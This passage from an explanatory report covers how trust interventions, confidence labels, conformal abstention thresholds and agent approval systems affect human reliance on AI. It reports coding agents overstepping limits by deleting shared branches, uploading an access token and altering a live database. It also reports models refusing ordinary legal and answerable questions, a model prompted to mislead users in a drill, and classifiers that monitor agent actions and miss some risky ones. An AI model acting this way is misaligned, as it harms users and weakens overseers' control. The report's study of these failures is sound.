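| Trust above 8 | Bad advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These figures cover only decisions in which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so 67.8% is not the participants' accuracy on the whole task. Across all moments of extreme trust, the rates of over-reliance and under-reliance added up to 83.5% without the intervention and 68.2% with it. People therefore accepted good advice more often than bad advice by 16.5 percentage points without the intervention and 31.8 points with it. The intervention made them better at telling good advice from bad, which few of the other measures did.

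However, the result comes from few people. Moments of extreme trust made up only part of each session, and some participants had hardly any. When Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the earlier experiments by person instead of by decision, most groups had fewer than ten people with enough of these moments to calculate over-reliance or under-reliance. The trends were similar, but a few unusual participants could have changed them.

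The comparison may also be biased because an intervention can change people's trust, and therefore who later reports extreme trust. Someone who still rates the AI at 9 after reading several counter-reasons may differ from someone who gives the same rating without having seen any. Random assignment makes the groups comparable as a whole, but not necessarily at the moments when people report extreme trust. The experiment with Llama also had no group that always saw explanations, so the evidence that adaptive use is better than constant use comes only from the simulated AI.

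The participants also based their trust on immediate feedback, which chatbot users rarely get. In daily life, trust may depend more on how fluent or agreeable the answers are, so the interventions might work differently.

Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust isn't always excessive. If an AI is right 99% of the time, a user who rates it at 9 may be judging it well. Showing that user a counter-reason every time would cast doubt on 99 sound answers for each wrong one. A better trigger would compare the user's trust with the AI's reliability on that kind of question, but the system would have to estimate both.

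### Can a system tell how much a user trusts it?

Few people would rate their trust after every chatbot answer, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer it from the record of past decisions. One of their five methods updates a running estimate:

new estimate = r × latest result + (1 − r) × old estimate

The latest result is +1 if the AI was right and −1 if it was wrong, and r sets how quickly old results lose their influence. If r is 0.2 and the estimate starts at 0, two right answers raise it to 0.36, and a wrong one then lowers it to about 0.09. Other methods used the AI's accuracy over the last five questions or compared its record with the user's.

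The researchers scored each method on how well it detected moments of high or low trust, using a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of flagged moments that are real, with recall, the share of real moments that the method flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. If there are 100 moments of high trust and a method flags 100 moments but gets only 50 right, its precision and recall are both 50%, so its F1 is 0.5. The best of the five methods scored 0.495 for high trust, and a different one scored best for low trust, at 0.500. With a detector like this, about half the counter-reasons could go to people who don't have high trust, some of whom may already be rejecting good advice.

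The task would be even harder in practice, because all of these methods used information about whether the system's earlier answers had been right, which a chatbot usually doesn't have.

How users handle an answer may be a more useful signal. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of over-reliance in people working on tasks with planted misinformation. Users who over-relied heavily might skim a response and paste all of it, and they often returned to the AI's responses during the task. Software can record these actions without asking users about trust. But pasting a correct answer looks much like pasting a wrong one, so these signs may be better for finding users who don't check answers than for finding the errors they miss.

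### Planting errors to test people

An employer could test reliance directly. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly putting mistakes into the AI advice that staff receive and checking whether staff catch them. The idea comes from phishing simulations, in which a company sends its own employees fake scam emails. To show how easily this could work with a chatbot, Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o mini to mislead the user convincingly, and it attributed a particular heart sound to the wrong disorder. Without the instruction, it usually gave the correct answer.

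Those running a drill would first choose an error that a competent person should catch, then assess the risk. Afterwards, they would check that nobody had acted on the false advice, explain the exercise to staff and offer help to those who had missed the error. For these staff, a warning might be enough at first, followed by training if the problem continued. Hunter and colleagues would not run drills during medical emergencies. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, they would run them only in a separate training environment.

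Drills could provide the missing long-term evidence, because an employer can repeat them for months during ordinary work. So far they are a proposal, and no trial has shown that they reduce over-reliance. Hunter and colleagues point out that staff might become anxious, start rejecting good advice or switch to AI tools that the employer can't monitor.

Scoring the drills fairly would be difficult too. As in the experiments, an employer would also need to know how often staff reject sound advice and whether they would have made the same mistake unaided. A few drills also give little evidence about any one person. Among people who catch 80% of errors, about 49% would miss at least one error in three drills.

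### When the displayed confidence is wrong

Some systems show a confidence percentage with each answer, and a low percentage is a kind of warning. To make the percentages meaningful, developers can run the model on questions with known answers, group its answers by raw confidence score and calculate what percentage of each group is right. If 80% of the answers in a group are right, the system can display 80% for future answers with similar scores.

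Confidence labels may stop matching the model's accuracy after an update. If answers labelled 80% are now right 90% of the time, the label encourages under-reliance, and if they are right only 65% of the time, it encourages over-reliance. A change in what people ask can have the same effect even if the model stays the same. Developers therefore need to repeat the test after each update and from time to time in between. Estimating a rate of 80% to within 4 percentage points takes about 400 test answers in each group.

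Users are unlikely to notice when an AI's displayed confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with the help of an AI. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised the mismatch. Guessing at random whether the confidence was too low, about right or too high would have been correct 33% of the time.

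The AI's confidence numbers still affected what people did. People followed wrong advice 41% of the time with the overconfident AI, compared with 28% with the well-calibrated one. They rejected right advice 83% of the time with the underconfident AI, compared with 73% with the well-calibrated one. The AI's help improved accuracy in all three groups, by 11.9 percentage points with the well-calibrated AI, 7.2 with the overconfident one and 6.5 with the underconfident one.

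In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on each practice question. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI recognised the problem. People with the overconfident AI followed less wrong advice than before but also rejected more right advice, and their results did not significantly improve. The explanation lowered their trust in the AI's answers as well as in its confidence percentages, much as a blunt warning would. Correcting the percentages is therefore better than telling users that the percentages are inaccurate.

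### The ethics of modelling trust

A system that can estimate a user's trust can also exploit it, for example by reassuring a customer who begins to doubt a product. Srinivasan and Thomason reject such uses and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust. Disclosure would help, but the company would still decide how much trust is too much. A company that earns more when people use its AI has a reason to act on low trust and overlook high trust. One that fears being sued over bad advice may do the reverse, and tolerate many rejections of good advice to avoid a few costly mistakes.

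Some of the methods in the experiments would be hard to defend in a real product. Participants were told that the AI was thinking when no extra reasoning was taking place. In the experiments with the simulated AI, the researchers had GPT-4o write convincing support for every possible answer, including wrong ones. Participants learned the correct answer moments later, but a patient or a client might never learn it. The version with Llama was more honest, because its reasons came from the model's own attempts at the question.

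Adapting explanations to users' trust also means some users don't see information that others do. Srinivasan and Thomason accept that showing information selectively won't suit every setting. A company could reduce the problem by letting every user open both the supporting reasons and the counter-reasons, and using its estimate of the user's trust only to decide which to show first. Wrong estimates would then do less harm, which matters as long as methods for estimating trust are no more accurate than those tested so far.

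## Can a system be built to stay silent or hand over when it is unsure?

Warnings, pauses and adaptive explanations all let the user see a wrong answer and leave them to decide what to do with it. A safety bound withholds doubtful answers before the user sees them, so even a rushed or trusting user can't over-rely on them. But when a withheld answer is right, the user loses it, whereas they could have ignored a warning they knew was unfounded and used the answer.

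### What a system can hold back

The simplest limit is abstention, where the system declines to answer. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of how models handle unanswerable questions, counts both "I don't know" and replies that point out a problem with the question as abstention. Claim filtering is less drastic because the system deletes only the doubtful statements from an answer. In a handover, the system passes the question to a person. Limits on what an AI may do, such as spending money, are a separate matter.

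A limit on subject blocks a kind of statement whether or not it is true. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a chatbot that talks to patients under the oversight of physicians and must not give individualised medical advice itself. Worried patients press for a diagnosis, and a model tuned to be helpful may give one despite its instructions, so the developers added a second program as a backup. It screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain medical advice, with up to three attempts per turn. The program only has to recognise advice, which is much easier than judging whether the advice is correct.

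Abstention does need that judgement, and models have been poor at making it unprompted. In AbstentionBench, even leading models of the time struggled to abstain when they should have, and training them to reason step by step made them worse at it. In medicine, *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that neither larger models nor models tuned to follow instructions were consistently better at abstaining. Engineers therefore often take the decision away from the model. They calculate a confidence score for each answer, using signals like those behind just-in-time warnings, and show the answer only if the score reaches a threshold.

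### Setting the threshold

The threshold could be a guess, but there is a method for choosing it that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for machine learning in general, and Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, applied it to language models. Their score was the number of sampled answers to a question that agreed with one another. The method has four steps:

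1. Collect n questions with known answers that played no part in building the system.
2. Have the system answer each question and record its confidence score.
3. At each possible threshold, count the errors, meaning questions that the system would answer and get wrong.
4. Choose the lowest threshold that satisfies this rule:

(errors + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ target

With 999 questions and a target of 5%, the rule allows 49 errors, because (49 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) is exactly 5%. The table uses invented numbers to show how this might look for a system that samples ten answers to each question.

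| Answers that must agree | Questions answered (of 999) | Answered wrongly | (errors + 1) ÷ 1,000 | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 999 | 200 | 20.1% | 20% |
| 5 of 10 | 820 | 139 | 14.0% | 17% |
| 7 of 10 | 640 | 93 | 9.4% | 15% |
| 9 of 10 | 400 | 49 | 5.0% | 12% |
| 10 of 10 | 250 | 24 | 2.5% | 10% |

The rule picks 9 of 10, the lowest threshold that meets the target.

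The added 1 stands for the next question a real user will ask. Even if the system answers it wrongly, there are at most 50 errors among the 1,000 questions. If the new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that it is one of the errors is at most 5%. The full proof also relies on the fact that raising the threshold can only remove answers, so it never adds an error.

The added 1 matters most when there are few test questions. With fewer than 19, no threshold can meet a 5% target, even one that lets no errors through, so the system has to abstain every time.

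### What the 5% does not cover

The last column of the table shows the catch. The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declined. At the chosen threshold, the system answers only 400 questions and gets 49 of them wrong, so about 12% of the answers that users actually see are wrong. A user who hears "at most 5% errors" will probably expect one wrong answer in 20, but will get about one in eight. In general:

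share of answers that are wrong = share of all questions answered wrongly ÷ coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that a system that never answers has an error rate of zero by the first measure, so they also try to keep abstentions to a minimum.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If 80% of the questions are about travel and the rest are about drugs, a system that gives wrong answers to 2% of the travel questions and 17% of the drug questions still meets a 5% target. The guarantee also averages over the sets of test questions the developers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through wrong answers to more than 5% of questions.

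Most importantly, the guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. As with displayed confidence, this may stop being true when the model is updated or people ask different questions. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested related methods on six openly available models. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another where the model's error rate was above the target, the error limit failed in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold as feedback arrived did not fix this at any of the seven settings tested. A company that sets its threshold using exam questions therefore has little assurance that the error limit will hold for its customers' questions.

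### Bounding the answers people see

Users would benefit more from a limit on the share of wrong answers among those they receive. The simple rule can't provide this limit, because raising the threshold can increase that share. Suppose a system gives 400 answers, 49 of them wrong, and a stricter threshold removes 100 right answers and 5 wrong ones. The share of wrong answers rises from 12% to 15%. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that their rule can fail badly when a stricter threshold can either raise or lower the error measure.

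*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case in which a published rule for setting the threshold misses its target. The paper's method starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data, then searches a limited distance beyond it for one that lets the system answer more questions. This keeps the guarantee, but the system can answer few additional questions when the starting threshold is only just safe.

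No method can escape the arithmetic, however. If a system's usual error rate is above the target, it has to leave some questions unanswered, and Kotte gives the minimum:

smallest share left unanswered = (error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target)

A model that is wrong 24% of the time must decline at least 15.6% of questions to lower its error rate to 10% on those it answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that legal research tools made errors in about one in six queries, even though they looked up documents before answering. A tool with that error rate would have to decline at least 12% of queries to lower it to one in 20.

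These minimums assume that the system withholds only wrong answers. Real scores also withhold right ones, so how much the system must withhold depends largely on the quality of the score. In *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026), two scores kept the error rate among accepted programs within the same 20% limit. With one, the system refused 30% of the tasks. With the other, based on the probability the model assigned to its own text, it refused over 80%. A low error rate is therefore meaningless without the coverage (the share of tasks answered), and *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) argues for comparing methods only at the same coverage.

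### A medical test

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, measured how often a model is wrong when its repeated answers all agree. They had Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, answer each question from a medical exam benchmark eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, and the shared answer was wrong on 100 of those (13.4%). On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

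When all eight answers agree, the team's system checks whether their explanations support one another. It then searches for evidence against the answer, shows it to the model and has it answer eight more times. The model changed wrong answers more often (14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test) than right ones (3.3% to 5.5%). A score combining both checks was useful but far from decisive. Given one right and one wrong unanimous answer, it would rank the right one higher about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

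With a target of at most 15% errors among its answers, the system answered about 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering all of them would also have met the target on average, with an error rate of 13.4%. The system withheld answers because there were too few test questions to establish this with statistical confidence. With more test questions, it answered about nine in ten.

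Out of every 100 unanimous questions, the bound prevented roughly 8 wrong answers but also withheld 36 right ones. A hospital might accept that trade-off if a clinician promptly handles the unanswered questions, but a patient using a chatbot alone at night might not.

### Removing doubtful claims

Withholding a long answer because of one bad sentence can discard a lot of correct information. Claim filtering tries to keep the correct parts. In the process described in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), software splits the answer into separate claims, scores each one and drops those below a threshold. A language model then merges the remaining claims into a new answer. Developers use test questions to set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of filtered answers contain no unsupported claim.

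Filtering has the same weakness as the error rate of a system that never answers: an answer with every claim removed contains no unsupported claim, so it counts as a success. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, avoid hiding this by reporting how many answers were left. They tested filtering on systems that decide for themselves what to look up, using GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 model, and the much older Llama 3.1 8B. These are their results at a 95% target:

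| Model | Question set | Questions that kept any answer | Remaining answers fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 36% | 95% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Natural Questions | 17% | 89% |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 51% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 39% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Natural Questions | 21% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 60% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers were fully supported before filtering. After filtering, out of 100 questions, about 15 had a fully supported answer, 2 had an answer with an unsupported claim, and 83 had no answer. Counting the unanswered questions as supported gives a score of about 98%, which fits the definition but would badly mislead anyone looking for a reliable system.

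The experiment was small, with 60 questions in each set and only 30 of them used to choose the threshold. With so few answers, a 95% target means that the single highest-scoring unsupported claim sets the threshold, so one high-scoring claim can remove most of the later answers. A claim counted as supported if the model that wrote the answer judged that the retrieved documents supported it, so a true claim that the documents didn't mention counted as unsupported. Because each model judged its own answers, the two models' figures aren't strictly comparable.

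Other work has found similar losses, though. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used older models on questions that need several searches. At a 90% target, 32% to 78% of responses had any content left, and at 95%, 10% to 51% did. *COIN* (2025) argues that filtering also removes many accurate claims, so what remains may be vague.

A system can also mark doubtful sentences instead of removing them. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of threshold rule to flag sentences in AI-written medical summaries, leaving the text intact for a clinician to review. The flags covered 8% to 24% of the sentences, depending on the type of document, and caught 83% to 95% of those that another AI had labelled as unsupported. This is a just-in-time warning with a statistically chosen threshold. It suits a reader who can check flagged sentences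 against the patient's record, but would be less useful to a patient reading the summary at home.

### Needless refusal

A refusal is needless if the withheld answer would have been right. The user loses good advice, as in under-reliance, although the user did not choose to reject it. In the invented example above, the threshold of 9 in 10 withholds 599 answers, of which 448 were right and 151 were wrong, or about three needless refusals for every error prevented.

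Showing those 599 answers with a warning might work better than withholding them. Suppose that users then accept 60% of the right answers and 45% of the wrong ones, as in the blunt-warning example at the start. They would accept 269 right answers and 68 wrong ones, a ratio of about four to one. Withholding all the answers is better only if a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as a right one does good. A wrong drug dose could easily do that much harm, but a wrong recipe probably wouldn't. The case for withholding is stronger if the system hands the question to a competent person instead of just refusing, because the user still gets an answer.

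Some needless refusals come from the wording of the prompt rather than from uncertainty. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to a question made every tested model abstain much more often. When the option was removed, the models correctly answered most of the questions they had abstained on. A developer who counted those refusals as uncertainty would have overestimated how often the models were unsure.

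Subject matter can have a similar effect. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), small models that organisations run on their own computers refuse too often in criminal law. Lawyers and courts have ordinary reasons to discuss violent crimes, so a model that refuses because of the topic alone is of little use to them.

A model that refuses often can also look reliable without being very useful. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, cite a test in which a large Llama 3.1 model had the lowest rate of false answers among the questions it attempted, but refused 57% of the questions it should have been able to answer.

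Handing over every question the system declines to answer works only if staff are available to answer them. If a service receives 1,000 questions a day and its system answers 400, staff have to deal with the other 600. At ten minutes each, that is 100 hours of work a day. An organisation that can't pay for this will either loosen the threshold or let the queue grow, and a reply that arrives after the user has made their decision helps them no more than a refusal.

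### How people respond to refusals

Nahar, Lee and colleagues asked 599 Americans to rate 18 replies from an AI. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals, and the remaining replies were split evenly between true and false answers. Participants rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, which means many of them noticed something was wrong, but they were still more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

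Satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged just over 1.2 on a five-point scale. Adding a short reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.91 when there were two refusals, but made no significant difference when there were four. Participants mostly disliked the refusals themselves, and their overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

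In professional work, a refusal can be more welcome. *Learning from AVA* (2026) reports interviews with users of an AI assistant for research on policy and development. Most preferred an explicit "I don't know" to speculation when the work was important, but others found it an obstacle. One user thought the assistant should point to someone who might know, as a person would. Another said that if it kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google." Switching tools affects safety as well as convenience, because a limit on one assistant doesn't protect a user who takes the question to a tool without one.

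### Does silence make the other answers more convincing?

Users might trust a system's answers more if it sometimes declines to answer because it is unsure. That added trust would be useful if the answers really were better, but it would also make the remaining errors harder to catch. At the threshold in the invented example, one answer in eight is still wrong, and the user has no sign of which one.

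Participants in the study by Nahar, Lee and colleagues did not rate answers from an AI that sometimes refused as more accurate or more confident than answers from one that never refused. They had no reason to, because the researchers had placed the refusals without regard to difficulty, so half of the remaining answers were false in every group. The result shows that people don't automatically read refusals as a sign of high standards. The study didn't test what they would conclude after months with a system whose refusals filtered out bad answers.

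People's actions may differ from what they say. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) asked 455 people to make eight personal finance decisions, with an AI responding to their first answer each time. For about half of the participants, the AI showed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

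| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves highly on finance (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

People who considered themselves experts were more likely to take the AI's advice when it sometimes abstained. Acceptance fell among the others, but the drop was not statistically significant. The experts' confidence in the AI's recommendations did not rise, so they don't seem to have thought the advice was better. Wolczynski and colleagues think that constant advice tired the experts who received it. Experts with the abstaining AI reported less mental effort, and their acceptance of advice held steady over the session, while the other experts' acceptance fell. But by the researchers' estimate, lower effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points of extra acceptance, so most of the effect remains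 unexplained.

All of the AI's advice in this experiment was sound, so accepting more of it was either helpful or harmless. Experts who had the abstaining AI were more often right in the end, though that analysis was exploratory. If some of the advice had been wrong, the same willingness to accept it could have become over-reliance. Neither study ran the experiment most directly relevant to safety, which would compare how often people accept the *remaining wrong answers* of a system that abstains and one that doesn't.

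### Who should move the threshold?

A threshold is easier to adjust than a habit of refusing that a model has learned in training, because changing it doesn't require retraining the model. That raises the question of who gets to adjust it, since the best setting depends on whose costs count. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proposes checking three quantities together: the error rate among answers, the share of questions answered, and the value of the answers minus the cost of abstaining. Adding the harm of a wrong answer to the last of these gives a rule for a single question:

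answer if the chance of being wrong < (benefit of a right answer + cost of abstaining) ÷ (benefit of a right answer + harm of a wrong one)

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to a patient, a wrong one does 9 units of harm, and a refusal does no harm because a nurse is available. The system should then answer only if the chance of error is below 10%. Suppose a right answer is also worth 1 to the company running the system. If each refusal costs the company 1 in lost custom and a wrong answer costs it only 2, because the patient bears most of the harm, the company does best by answering whenever the chance of error is below 67%. If a wrong answer could bring a lawsuit costing 99 and refusals cost the company nothing, its limit is 1%. Both limits are rational for the company but worse for the patient than 10%.

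Users and training methods both push the developer of a general chatbot towards having it answer even when it is unsure. If people prefer false answers to refusals, a model tuned on their ratings may learn to guess, as Nahar, Lee and colleagues warn. They also cite research suggesting that common accuracy tests encourage guessing, since a lucky guess scores a point and "I don't know" scores none. Fear of scandal pushes the other way, mainly on subjects like medicine and law. The developer also knows the least about who is asking and what is at stake.

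An organisation that deploys the system, such as a hospital, is better placed to set the threshold, because it knows how much harm an error would do and has its own records to test the system on. Bedi and colleagues recommend a strict target where an error would do serious harm, as in a plan for medication after discharge, and a looser one where a later reader will still check the source. They also say that each new setting needs its own calibration on local examples. But the hospital pays the staff who handle the cases handed over, so it has a reason to loosen the threshold when they are busy, which may be when mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed.

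Users know best what they need an answer for. Someone checking a hunch may want every guess the system has, while someone about to act on the answer may want only the safest. But the people most inclined to loosen the limit may be those it protects most. In the study by Nahar, Lee and colleagues, participants with a strong dislike of uncertainty preferred the AI that never refused, and they were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. The organisation could sensibly set the loosest limit it can defend and let users tighten it.

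Trying several thresholds on the test questions and keeping the most attractive one also invalidates the original guarantee. Bedi and colleagues' method for finding omissions from summaries avoids this problem. It tests a range of settings in a fixed order and jointly certifies all those that pass, so a hospital can choose any of them. A chatbot developer could offer users a similar choice and show, for each setting, the share of questions the chatbot answers and the share of those answers that are wrong.

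## Do approval requests and permission settings work when AI acts for the user?

An AI agent carries out tasks for the user, such as sending email, buying things or editing code, instead of only answering questions. A user can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but noticing that an agent has emailed the wrong person doesn't help much once the email is sent. The system therefore has to hold back doubtful actions as well as doubtful answers, most commonly by asking the user first.

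Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from the company's internal log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agents were trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

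An agent's action can be wrong without a factual error. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies on their own computer. Over-reliance here means allowing an action the user would have refused if they had understood it, and under-reliance means refusing a useful one. The usual two-stage experiment doesn't fit because the user has no first answer to compare with the agent's, so researchers plant dangerous requests or grade the agent's actions afterwards.

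### Approvals, permissions and fixed limits

An approval request pauses the agent before a risky step until the user allows or refuses it. A permission setting lets the user allow or block a class of actions in advance, for example by letting an agent read a calendar but not change it. A fixed limit applies whatever the user clicks. It might be a spending cap, an account that can draft emails but not send them, or a sandbox, which is an isolated workspace the agent can't leave without permission.

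Approval requests require the user's attention every time, while permission settings require it once, when the user may not yet know what the agent will do. A spending cap of $50 limits the total loss to $50 even if the user approves everything, but it doesn't prevent a mistaken $40 purchase.

### What current agents ask

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer. OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, are personal agents. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each Dot has its own computer, works in the apps the user connects, and follows the user's rules about what it may do on its own.

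| Agent | When it asks the user | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Before running commands or modifying files | Always allow certain commands, or turn requests off |
| Claude Code, auto mode | When an automated check has blocked it repeatedly, or when it needs the user's go-ahead | Add blocking rules, list trusted places, or switch modes |
| Codex, standard mode | Before using the internet or leaving its workspace | Add exceptions, or turn on automatic review or full access |
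| Dots | Before purchases and other actions that need approval | Set custom rules for what it may do alone |

Claude Code used to ask for approval by default, but in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). According to OpenAI's guide to permission modes, Codex still asks by default, and users of the desktop app have to enable the other modes in settings.

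OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price after the user has bought it. A Dots agent can detect the lower price and check the shop's policy by itself, but it starts a refund request only once the user approves. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that subscribers in the United States approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

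Other companies involve the user at similar points. Mistral's work agent asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. xAI advises users to write narrow rules instead of allowing everything in the browser, and to take over the agent's computer when entering passwords and confirming payments.

The person who changes a setting isn't always the person using the agent. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, an agent that an employee builds for colleagues needs human approval by default before it changes data, but its author can alter this setting. Colleagues may then get fewer approval requests than they would have chosen.

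### How often people approve

The most detailed figures come from Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers. Users accepted 93% of approval requests according to Anthropic's earlier article, and 97% according to its August 2026 article.

Many users also stop the requests from appearing. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all requests turned off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found overly broad rules among its own staff.

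People give AI agents more autonomy as they gain experience with them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reported. Among people with 750 or more sessions, the figure was over 40%. They also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, according to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki.

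Together, the two trends could mean that experienced users stop checking each step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something looks wrong. But interruptions may have risen partly because people who have turned approval requests off can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while those who approve each command can refuse one. The rate also doesn't show why people interrupted. They may have spotted a danger or just thought of something to add. An interruption can also come too late to prevent a file from being deleted.

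Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that heavily may have been willing to delegate from their first week.

### Delegation or inattention?

A user is justified in letting an agent proceed unchecked if it is reliable at that kind of task, or if mistakes are easy to find and undo. Approving a request without taking in what it would do is inattention. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

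A careful user and a careless one can have the same approval rate. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. A fairly careful user who refuses 4 of the dangerous requests and 26 safe ones approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but will probably catch none of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's 97% figure could therefore come from careful users of a reliable agent, although Anthropic takes it as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

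Anthropic's experiment is much better evidence. A research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent in a test environment, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

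That decline looks like warning fatigue developing within a single session, though testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Programmers might be more careful with their own code than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. Still, approving a clearly dangerous command is hard to describe as justified delegation.

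Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and users usually have an opinion about that. Plans may also deserve rejection more often, and users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because it is dangerous. But the difference suggests that users haven't simply stopped reading what the agent shows them.

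To tell whether people in real use are delegating sensibly or not paying attention, a company would need to report refusals of dangerous and safe requests separately, for both new and experienced users. It could measure refusals of dangerous requests by planting harmless imitations of them, as in the reliance drills described earlier. It could also check where people turn approval requests off. Someone who delegates sensibly would turn them off for work on a disposable copy and keep them on for a live database, while an inattentive user would treat both alike. The company could also ask people, shortly after they click, what they have just approved.

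### Letting a second AI approve

If people approve nearly everything, a system could ask them rarely and have software review the actions instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without approval, partly because programmers can review and reverse the edits. A second AI model, called a classifier, judges most other actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action it should block.

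The classifier works in two steps. In Anthropic's measurements, a fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5% of safe actions and missed 6.6% of overeager ones. A slower check then reviews the actions the filter flagged. With both steps, the system blocked only 0.4% of safe actions but missed 17% of overeager ones, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted.

Codex combines a similar reviewer with a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, the user would have received 720 requests.

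Anthropic and OpenAI both sell these agents and benefit if users accept fewer interruptions, so an outside test is valuable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the instructions left open what the agent could touch or how much damage it might do. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, used 128 scenarios, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. These produced 253 actions, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

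| Test | Risky actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actions from employees' sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
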